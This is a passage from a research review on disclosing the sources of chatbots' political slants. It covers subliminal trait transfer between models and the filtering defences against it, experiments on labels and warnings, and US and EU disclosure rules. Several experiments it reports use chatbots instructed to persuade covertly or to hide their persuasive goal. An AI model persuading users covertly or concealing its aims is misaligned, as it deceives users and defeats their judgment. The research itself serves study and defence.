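Nief and colleagues also found the effect fragile. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9%, when the system prompt was the same as in training. With no system prompt, it named them in only 12.9%. The effect appeared when they trained a small add-on to the model (LoRA) and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Still, Cloud and colleagues reliably produced it in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's training service, and OpenAI doesn't publish how that service works.

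Influence estimates don't depend on what a document is about, so they might work where a search fails. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026), using them to filter out as little as 10% of the examples removed much of the effect for some animals and models, but the results were inconsistent. Finding the few revealing positions usually worked better, but it requires comparison with other teachers that have different traits. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that such methods require knowing the trait in advance, and an auditor looking for an unknown slant wouldn't know it.

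Most of these experiments concern favourite animals, and political views might not pass between models in the same way. If they can, a record of which model wrote each piece of training text would help an auditor more than a search of the text itself. The transfer seems to need a shared base model, so the auditor could use the record to identify where it could have happened.

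## What do these labels do to the people who read them?

Few readers will search a model's training data. Most will see only a link, a label or a warning beside an answer. Even when these are accurate, they help only if readers end up trusting the answer about as much as it deserves. Experiments usually measure how much people say they trust an answer or how much it changes their opinion, and either can change without the other.

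### Random links raise trust too

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the participant's group, the answers had zero, one or five citations. Some participants got links relevant to the answer, while others got links the software picked at random from earlier participants' questions.

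Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjusting for age, politics and other traits, relevant links added 0.39 points and random ones about 0.13. Ding and colleagues state in their abstract that trust rose even with random links, but they didn't test that small difference separately. They also analysed 3,040 ratings as if each came from a different person, so all their results are less certain than they look.

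The software found even the relevant links by searching Google for the finished answer, so they were post-rationalizations by design, not its sources. The participants couldn't know this, and they trusted the answers more.

People checked a link in only 193 of the 1,976 answers with links, or about 10%. "Checking" meant hovering over the citation to see the web address, so even these people may not have read the page. They had less trust in the answers they checked, perhaps because suspicious people check more. When they had checked a random link, their average trust was 7.55, no higher than for answers without citations. Random links therefore seem to increase trust mainly when people don't check them.

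### Telling readers that the model is against their party

A statement about a model's politics can have the opposite effect. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans each discuss one of their economic beliefs with ChatGPT for three rounds. Most academic economists reject these beliefs, one of which was that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing. The researchers told the model to argue for the economists' consensus and not to make anything up.

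Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party. Republicans read about left-leaning material from universities and the mainstream media, and Democrats read about right-leaning material from cable news and X. A stronger version also described political donations and remarks by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and showed a photo of him beside Nancy Pelosi or Donald Trump.

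Participants rated their agreement with the mistaken belief from 0 to 4. The conversation lowered this rating by 1.20 points without a warning, 0.93 with the milder warning and 0.86 with the stronger one. The stronger warning cut persuasion by 28%, with a 95% confidence interval of 16% to 40%. Among people who had held the belief firmly, the share who gave it up completely fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. The tables in an earlier version, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), show no measurable effect from a general note that AI systems can be biased, with no party named.

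The transcripts suggest that people keep engaging with a source they distrust. Participants who had seen the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more, but were not measurably more dismissive. Another model judged arguing and dismissiveness by comparing the conversations in pairs. DiGiuseppe and Robison think the warning made people look harder for objections, to defend their party's side. Their measure of dismissiveness was less reliable than their measure of arguing, so some people may also have dismissed the model.

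Democrats and Republicans talked to the same model after reading opposite warnings about its political bias. Each warning cited only true facts, but the two couldn't both be accurate about which way the model leaned overall. The model became less persuasive to members of both parties, and the size of the drop did not differ significantly between them. A bias warning can apparently reduce persuasion whether or not it is accurate.

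### What the chatbot is and what it is trying to do

Many proposed labels reveal only that a text comes from an AI. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, credited to an expert AI model, a human expert or no one. The messages moved support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The labels made no significant difference to this effect, although 92% of the people who saw a label believed the label.

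The same holds for live conversations. In July 2026, just before an EU rule on identifying chatbots took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk to a campaign's chatbot, which argued for one of 60 policies. They varied only what people read about it:

| What people saw | Rise in support, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 points |
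| An "AI-generated" card and banner | 13.1 points |
| The same, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label gave people little new information. In every group, 98% to 99% knew they had talked to a chatbot, and 29.5% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. The fuller card told readers that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion", which position it would argue for, and that it had instructions to hide this goal. The experiment can't show which of these details mattered. It also used only issues on which an earlier study had found chatbots fairly persuasive.

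The fuller card also made people find the campaign's methods less acceptable and support stronger penalties against it. That reaction gives campaigns a reason to describe their chatbots misleadingly, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

An AI label can matter when it gives readers reason to doubt the evidence for a claim. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on posts with AI-generated images lowered belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments. A photo seems to show that something happened, so it matters whether a camera took it, but an argument about rent control, for example, doesn't depend on its author in that way.

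Even a general warning about motives can make AI less persuasive. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warned some of 3,208 Americans that developers and others can prompt models to persuade, and that models may present evidence selectively. Across two experiments, the warnings cut persuasion by 48% without significantly lowering people's trust in AI as a whole. In one experiment, also telling some people which side the model would argue for made no significant difference.

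This seems to conflict with DiGiuseppe and Robison's finding that a general note about bias had no effect. One plausible reason is that their note described an imperfect tool, whereas Orchinik and Rand's described a possible persuader. The experiments also differed in their topics and some of their models, so this explanation is a guess.

Warnings about sycophancy have been less successful. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made it seem less objective and trustworthy. But people felt just as sure they were in the right, and were no more willing to make amends. The data don't rule out a small effect.

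That result is relevant to political answers, which can also be sycophantic. A note such as "I may be agreeing with you because of what you told me" could make a chatbot look more honest without making its answer less influential.

### Slant without a label

Readers often see a slant in an answer for themselves, in which case they may not need a label. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two colleagues, in which more than 10,000 Americans rated answers by 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. xAI advertises its models as unbiased, but participants rated them the second furthest left among the eight companies' models.

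When researchers told models to be neutral, people found the answers less biased and better, and were more willing to trust them. But the preference for balance may be modest. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), participants gave high ratings to 42% of balanced answers, 37% of ordinary ones and 34% of one-sided ones.

Hall warned that an answer can seem neutral and be wrong, or seem biased because it states a fact. A neutral tone may also give readers less reason to ask where the answer comes from.

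Noticing a slant may not protect people from it either. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), people who worked with a politically biased model moved their proposed budgets towards its political side, even when they were on the opposite side. About 54% of them recognised the bias, but this didn't reduce its effect. The researchers asked about bias only after the conversation, so the comparison is an imperfect test. A warning beforehand might also work better, because people could judge each argument as they read it.

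How much harm an undisclosed slant does in ordinary use is a separate question. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and gave it to 3,160 Americans for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's version argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject was relevant. Another group used the ordinary version for the eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

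| Treatment | Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | Shift in support for $1,500 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never encountered the subject. Even those who saw the arguments shifted their views by only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, possibly because the mentions were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open version.

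Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that uses hidden persuasion may lose customers.

A hidden slant on one issue therefore seems to move opinion little in everyday use. But the instruction was deliberately mild, and the experiment is weaker evidence about people who ask a chatbot directly how to vote. Those answers are entirely about politics, as in the experiments where chatbots moved people by ten points or more. Labels would do the most good on such answers, and a chatbot could leave them off recipes and travel plans.

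### When should the origin of an argument count?

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results support the case for labels, since readers who knew the chatbot's purpose discounted what it told them. The case against labels is that they encourage people to commit the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim true or false solely because of where it came from. Examples are "Landlords say rent control reduces supply, so it doesn't" and "My party says it, so it's true."

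DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants are a borderline case of the fallacy. They answered the model's arguments, which people who commit it don't do. But the model had the same instructions in every group, and participants who had read the warning were less persuaded. They seem to have held a source linked to the other party to a higher standard.

In the readers' defence, few people can check trade economics in a three-round chat, so they have to rely partly on the model's honesty. Evidence of bias is a reason to rely on it less. Nobody can tell whether the 28% discount was too large without knowing how biased the model was.

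As Loi argues, origin matters more for testimony than for an argument that readers can check themselves. It also matters when every statement in an answer is true but someone chose which ones to include.

To see how much that choice can matter, take the 16 studies of rent control and housing supply. Suppose a reader doesn't know Kholodilin's count and thinks it equally likely that 12 of them found a reduction or that only six did. An answer then cites four studies, all of which found one. If the model picked them at random, the chance of this is

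$$P(\text{four reductions} \mid k \text{ of } 16) = \binom{k}{4} \Big/ \binom{16}{4}$$

where *k* is the number of studies that found a reduction. The chance is 27.2% if *k* is 12 and 0.8% if *k* is 6. Four reductions are therefore 33 times as likely in the first case, and the reader should become 97% confident that 12 studies found one.

If the model picked only studies that supported a view against rent control, it would have found four in either case. The reader then learns nothing about the total from the answer and should stay at 50%. The four studies are still just as sound, so the label "this answer argues one side" should change only what the reader infers about the missing studies.

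### What a wrong label costs

The same example shows the cost of a mistake in each direction:

| How the model picked the studies | Reader's confidence if the label says "picked at random" | Reader's confidence if the label says "picked to suit one side" |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 97% (correct) | 50% (too low) |
| To suit one side | 97% (too high) | 50% (correct) |

A false warning makes the reader throw away good evidence, and a false assurance makes them trust a biased selection.

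The experiments give a rough idea of how large these harms are. When ChatGPT argued for the economists' consensus, about 12 more people in every 100 kept at least part of a firmly held mistaken belief if they saw the stronger warning. When a campaign hid its chatbot's purpose, people's views shifted about twice as far as when they knew it. Whether the warning or the concealment did more harm depends largely on whether the chatbot was right.

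People also follow labels that wrongly call a headline true or false. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 Americans rated their trust in political headlines on a five-point scale, then asked a chatbot to check them. One chatbot used left-leaning outlets and the other used right-leaning ones. The chatbots' verdicts were right at least 80% of the time. The table shows how trust changed in the two experiments.

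| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Calling a true headline false did about as much harm as correctly calling it true did good. Calling a false headline true had less effect, so mistakes that discredit true claims may be more harmful. The chatbot's political leaning made little difference.

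An affiliation label identifies who holds a view without passing judgment, and it could affect readers less than a bias label does. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite two studies in which information about a policy persuaded people just as well when it came with a conflicting cue from their party. If that holds here, "this is the Republican view" might put Democrats off less than "this model is biased against Democrats" does. A wrong affiliation label would still misinform them about what Republicans think, even if it didn't change their opinion of the policy.

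Leaving out a label can also mislead readers. He et al. describe earlier evidence that when some false stories carry warnings, people may believe the ones without warnings. Similarly, a chatbot that labels only the views it can attribute to a camp might make its other answers look neutral. It would better avoid this by writing "I couldn't tell which camp holds this view" than by leaving the label out.

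### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have compared accurate and inaccurate affiliation labels on the same answer. The studies described here tested citations, warnings, verdicts or statements of intent. The closest was by He and colleagues, whose chatbots marked left-leaning sources with blue badges and right-leaning ones with red. But the study didn't vary whether the colours were right, and the badges described the outlets cited, not the position in the answer.

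In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), researchers introduced a chatbot as a Democrat or a Republican and had it agree or disagree with the user. Most users rated how accurately it represented that party's views at or above the midpoint of the scale. People may therefore accept a party label fairly readily, though the study didn't set out to test incorrect labels.

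Labels can also affect how people read other texts. *Enhancing Media Literacy* (2024) found that people who had seen labels marking bias in news articles were better at spotting it in unlabelled articles on new topics. The effect was 0.42 standard deviations for labels made by people and 0.23 for those made by AI. If readers learn from affiliation labels in the same way, a chatbot that keeps mislabelling an economic argument as "conservative" could lead them to make the same mistake in other reading.

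A direct test would show people the same answer about rent control with a correct label, a wrong one or none. It would also need two versions of the answer, one that reports all 16 studies fairly and one that picks only those on one side. The measure of success would be

$$\text{discernment} = \text{shift from the fair answer} - \text{shift from the selective answer}$$

where each shift is how far the answer moves the reader's opinion. If both answers move people by 12 points without a label and by six with one, discernment is zero either way. Such a label would make readers harder to persuade but no better at telling a fair answer from a slanted one. The warning experiments can't rule that out, because none of them varied whether the chatbot's case was fair.

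## What do laws and developers require models to disclose?

A campaign's chatbot is less persuasive when its purpose is disclosed, so few campaigns will disclose it unless a law makes them. Governments have begun to require some disclosure, but neither the US government's purchasing rules nor the EU's main laws on AI and political advertising require a chatbot to name the camp that holds a view.

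### What American agencies may buy

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, sets two conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. A model must be "truth-seeking", which includes admitting uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. It must also be ideologically neutral, so its developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its outputs unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end ...".

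That exception makes the order partly a disclosure rule. The order's wording could allow a system prompt that tells a model to argue against rent control if users can easily see the instruction, but not if the vendor hides it. The rule also covers only what vendors do "intentionally", so a model that leans one way only because its training data happened to lean that way doesn't clearly break it.

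The order names only one example of an ideological dogma, "diversity, equity, and inclusion", and includes ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic racism under it. Vendors can therefore tell much more easily which progressive content could lose them a contract than which conservative content could.

The White House budget office explained how to apply the order in December 2025. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) sets a minimum that agencies must request from every vendor, and suggests further requests for riskier uses. These are the main ones:

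| Agencies must request | Agencies may also request |
|---|---|
| A policy on acceptable uses | System prompts, especially instructions for disputed questions |
| A model, system or data card, which usually summarises training, risks and test scores | Methods and results of bias tests, such as paired political prompts |
| Guides for users | The types of output that filters block |
| A way for users to report biased or untruthful answers | Features that make the model cite sources or show where its output came from |

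The last item on the right comes closest to disclosing where a viewpoint comes from, but it is optional, and a cited page may have had no influence on the answer.

Vendors give most of this information to the agency, not to the person who reads the answer. The order lets them comply by disclosing a system prompt, specifications or evaluations, but a document held by a contracting office is hardly "readily accessible" to a citizen using the agency's chatbot.

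Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that vendors may evaluate themselves and that the guidance includes no request for the sources of their training data. Agencies also have to change existing contracts only where practicable, and most of the big developers already had one. Developers' documents can be vague about data sources. In its system card for GPT-5, OpenAI mentions "diverse datasets" from the public internet, business partners, users and human trainers, which doesn't show which way the data lean.

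### The rules in late 2026

Agencies have written the order into contracts in different ways. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) contains a clause stricter than the order. The model's answers may not promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint unless a user asks for a particular perspective. The clause makes no exception for slants the vendor discloses.

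The vendor must also test for bias, check every year that the model still complies, and describe its system prompts on request. It must give notice before changing training data sources in ways likely to affect neutrality, though only "to the extent known and disclosable". If the vendor doesn't fix a violation, the department can withhold payment.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, took the opposite approach. According to the law firm Venable (2026), its June draft banned vendors from embedding partisan judgments through their choice of training data, fine-tuning, retrieved references or system prompts. That list covers most of the places a model's viewpoint can come from.

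Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the final version dropped the ban. Vendors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias. The government can run its own tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", which partly addresses Hickok's complaint about self-evaluation. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause took effect on October 19, 2026, and formal rulemaking will follow.

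Vendors must still supply documents tied to the order's principles when asked. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman welcomes the cuts as a sign of how unworkable the original requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that nobody knows exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means. An official could use the phrase against any view they dislike.

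The order remains in force. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that a Pentagon memo of October 20 called compliance mandatory and gave purchasing staff template contract wording. The budget office's guidance expires in December 2027 unless its director extends it.

### A machine, a sponsor and a summary

The EU's rules cover products offered to the public as well as those governments buy. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect it. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must say that AI produced it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

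These disclosures don't tell the reader where a viewpoint comes from. A chatbot could repeatedly argue against rent control and still comply with Article 50 by displaying "You are chatting with an AI". In experiments, labels of this kind did not change how persuasive a message was.

Article 53 of the same law comes closer to requiring disclosure of what shapes a model's viewpoints. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's template requires large developers to list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by how much content they took from each. A researcher could use this list to see whether a developer relied heavily on certain newspapers, but not to find out which articles the developer kept or how much each affected the model.

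Regulation (EU) 2024/900, which has applied in full since October 2025, requires every political advertisement to carry a label. The label must identify the advertisement as political, name the sponsor and whoever ultimately controls the sponsor, state which election, referendum or law the advertisement concerns, and disclose whether the advertiser targeted particular groups. A longer notice gives the amounts spent and where the money came from. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements in the EU rather than comply, so strict disclosure rules can also lead companies to withdraw the service being regulated.

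Three hypothetical chatbots argue against rent control before a German election. A political party runs the first, so its arguments would probably count as political advertising, and users should learn the party's name and which election the advertising concerns. A landlords' association pays the owner of the second to include its arguments, which would probably also count as political advertising if the aim is to influence the vote. The third leans against rent control because of its training, and nobody paid for that, so its users learn only that it is a machine.

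| Rule | What it makes visible | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| US order and guidance | Design choices and test results | Mainly the agency that buys the model |
| AI Act, Article 50 | That a machine is speaking or wrote the text | Users and readers |
| AI Act, Article 53 | Broad sources of training data | Anyone who looks up the summary |
| Regulation 2024/900 | Who paid, how much and for which vote | People who see the advertisement |

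The advertising regulation requires the disclosure that is most useful to readers, but it applies to the fewest answers because most chatbot answers about politics have no sponsor.

### What developers test

OpenAI and Anthropic publish their own tests of political bias. In October 2025, OpenAI described a set of about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic had five versions, ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative wording. Another model graded the answers for five faults:

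- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing without good reason

OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than its earlier models. Strongly liberal prompts caused more bias than strongly conservative ones. It also estimated that under 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. But most people use ChatGPT for things other than politics, so that figure is weak evidence about its answers to political questions.

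Anthropic's test, published in November 2025, used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair made the same request from opposite sides, such as an essay for a policy and one against it. A Claude model judged whether the two answers were equally detailed, engaged and well argued. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. All four models are now old.

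The same test also measured whether answers acknowledged opposing views. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness but acknowledged opposing views only 28% of the time. Both results are possible because a model can treat two sides equally while giving each user a one-sided essay.

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* criticises Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests for lacking transparency and notes that the industry has no shared benchmark. Anthropic has published its prompts and grading instructions, so outsiders can repeat its test, but OpenAI released too little for anyone to repeat its own.

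A perfect score on Anthropic's test wouldn't show that a model can disclose where a view comes from, because two equally good essays on rent control could pass without naming any person, party or study. A model could also lose marks for being accurate, because the pair looks uneven if one essay warns that most of the evidence points the other way and the other essay needs no such warning.

A list of sources also cannot replace a test of slant, because a chatbot's answers can lean the opposite way from the outlets it cites. Brookings gave two political quizzes to Truth Search, the chatbot of Trump's social media platform, Truth Social. The chatbot cited a handful of conservative outlets, often for articles that had little to do with the question, but its answers placed it on the left in both quizzes.

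Both developers also publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to describe significant views fairly and to give them attention in proportion to the evidence. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, calls for balanced information on political questions and for neutral rather than loaded terms. It also says Claude should be able to argue for a position in a way that its supporters would recognise.

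Neither document has a general rule that requires the model to name who holds each view. Anthropic also lets operators keep their system prompts confidential. Claude may refuse to reveal such a prompt but shouldn't deny having one, so a user can learn that the prompt exists without learning whether it affected the answer.

### Several views instead of one label

A chatbot could set out several positions and name who holds each, instead of labelling its own answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) calls a model "Overton pluralistic" if it presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, a term in political theory for the range of ideas that people consider acceptable to express at a given time.

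One way to score this is

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|V_{\text{answer}} \cap V|}{|V|}$$

where *V* is the set of reasonable positions on a question and *V*<sub>answer</sub> is the set that the answer represents. To take an invented list, suppose there are five positions on rent control:

1. Abolish it, because it reduces the supply of rental housing.
2. Abolish it, because owners have a right to set their own prices.
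3. Keep it, because it protects tenants from losing their homes.
4. Keep it, but exempt new buildings.
5. Replace it with payments to tenants on low incomes.

An answer that says "critics fear shortages, while supporters want to protect tenants" covers only the first and third, so its coverage is 40%, even though it sounds balanced.

Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, tested which views models will argue for. They had 27 models write an essay on each of the 62 Political Compass statements in the role of each of eight extreme characters, such as a right-wing authoritarian. GPT-3.5 Turbo then judged how far each essay agreed with the statement. These judgments gave each character a position on the compass, and the area between the positions was the model's window.

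| Model | Default position | Share of the compass covered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Left, socially liberal | 67.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | Left, socially liberal | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Left, socially liberal | 48.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Centre | 1.3% |

GPT-5 mini had one of the strongest default leanings but could also argue for one of the widest ranges of positions, so a model that leans one way can still argue for many others. Most models failed to argue for authoritarian views, or for views that combined free markets with social liberalism. That combination is roughly libertarianism, the source of the second position on the rent-control list.

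The study can't show whether models were unwilling or unable to write such essays. It also doesn't measure the quality of the arguments or show which statements caused difficulty. Most importantly, the models wrote each essay as one assigned character, so a model could play all eight well and still mention only two views when a user asks an ordinary question.

A newer benchmark, from *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025), tests ordinary answers. Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked 1,209 Americans to rate how well eight models' answers to 60 questions represented their views. A viewpoint counted as covered if the people who held it felt represented on average. The models' average coverage was between 0.35 and 0.41, where 1 would mean that every viewpoint was covered.

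### Omitted camps, weak versions and false balance

Any coverage score depends on who wrote the list of positions. If the list above had only "for" and "against", the two-sided answer would score 100%. Poole-Dayan and colleagues reduce this problem by finding the viewpoints among their participants, but they could still miss a view that is rare in the United States. Someone also has to decide which views are not "reasonable" and leave them out.

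Naming who holds each view adds another source of error. Models often misstate a party's position on a particular statement, so an answer that attributes five views to five parties could contain more false claims than one that names nobody. If no party holds a view, attributing it to "some tenants' groups" is accurate only if the model can name such a group.

An answer can also include a camp but give a weak version of its argument. "Libertarians oppose rent control because they dislike government" mentions the camp but leaves out its reason. A model judge might still count the view as covered. People who hold the view are better judges because they can tell whether the answer gives the reason they would give. That makes Poole-Dayan and colleagues' method stronger than a count of the camps mentioned, although people may feel better represented by a flattering version of their view than by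 an accurate one.

Changing the display might help too. In *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) propose showing several characters side by side, each with its own perspective, instead of one authoritative voice. They point out that researchers mostly evaluate such methods with automatic scores or expert ratings, not with users. The characters could also bring back the caricatures models tend to produce when imitating political groups.

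False balance is a harder problem. It means presenting two sides as equals when the evidence strongly favours one. In the Clark Center's New York poll, for example, only two of the 41 economists disagreed that a rent freeze would deter investment. The sentence "Some economists say a rent freeze would deter investment, while others disagree" is true and covers both sides, but a reader could easily imagine an even split.

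Presenting a comment from each side can make experts seem more divided, even when readers know how many hold each view. In a 2016 study, the psychologist Derek Koehler told people how a panel of economists had voted on various questions. Those who also read a comment from one economist on each side saw less agreement among the experts than those who saw only the vote counts. A chatbot that gives each camp a paragraph could have the same effect, so it should make the minority's paragraph shorter as well as giving the count.

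Evidence usually settles only part of a dispute. Economists mostly agree on whether a rent freeze deters investment, which is a factual question, but their agreement can't settle whether protecting current tenants is worth the lost investment, because that depends on values. The best answer would report that expert opinion leans heavily to one side on the first question, and would present the second as an open disagreement and name the camps.

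The Energy Department's clause makes such an answer risky for a vendor. Reporting the vote accurately could seem to "disadvantage" the minority's viewpoint, while leaving it out would make the answer less factual. The clause requires both neutrality and factual accuracy but doesn't state which takes priority. OpenAI's rule of giving attention in proportion to the evidence is clearer, provided the model judges the evidence correctly.

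### What models can supply and what needs records

Current models could make some of these disclosures, but most depend on information that a model doesn't have when it writes an answer.

| Disclosure | Can the model supply it? | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| That a machine is speaking | Yes | A fixed notice is enough |
| Several views and who holds them | Partly | Current manifestos, surveys or polls |
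| The instructions behind the answer | Partly, if the operator allows it | The system prompt itself |
| The pages it read | Not reliably | A log of searches and results |
| Its usual leaning | No | The developer's tests |
| Who paid for a message | No | Contracts and payments |
| Which training data shaped the view | No | The data, the filtering rules and experiments |

A service could start by logging the model's version, the system prompt, the searches, the pages retrieved and any stored information about the user for each answer. Most of this already passes through the company's computers, so keeping it costs little beyond storage, though it needs privacy protection. Investigators could use the log to rerun the question with one element removed, although the log itself wouldn't prove what caused the answer.

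Training records are harder to supply after a model is built, so the developer has to note during development which datasets it mixed, what it filtered out and what it told its human raters. Outsiders can compile some of these records for fully open models, whose training data anyone can inspect, but only the developer can do so for other models.

Laws that make the seller responsible for disclosure often apply to the wrong company, because agencies commonly buy models through resellers and software firms. The budget office acknowledges in its guidance that these companies can supply only what the developer chooses to share with them. A reseller can disclose the system prompt it wrote, but it may not know which training data led the model to argue against rent control.
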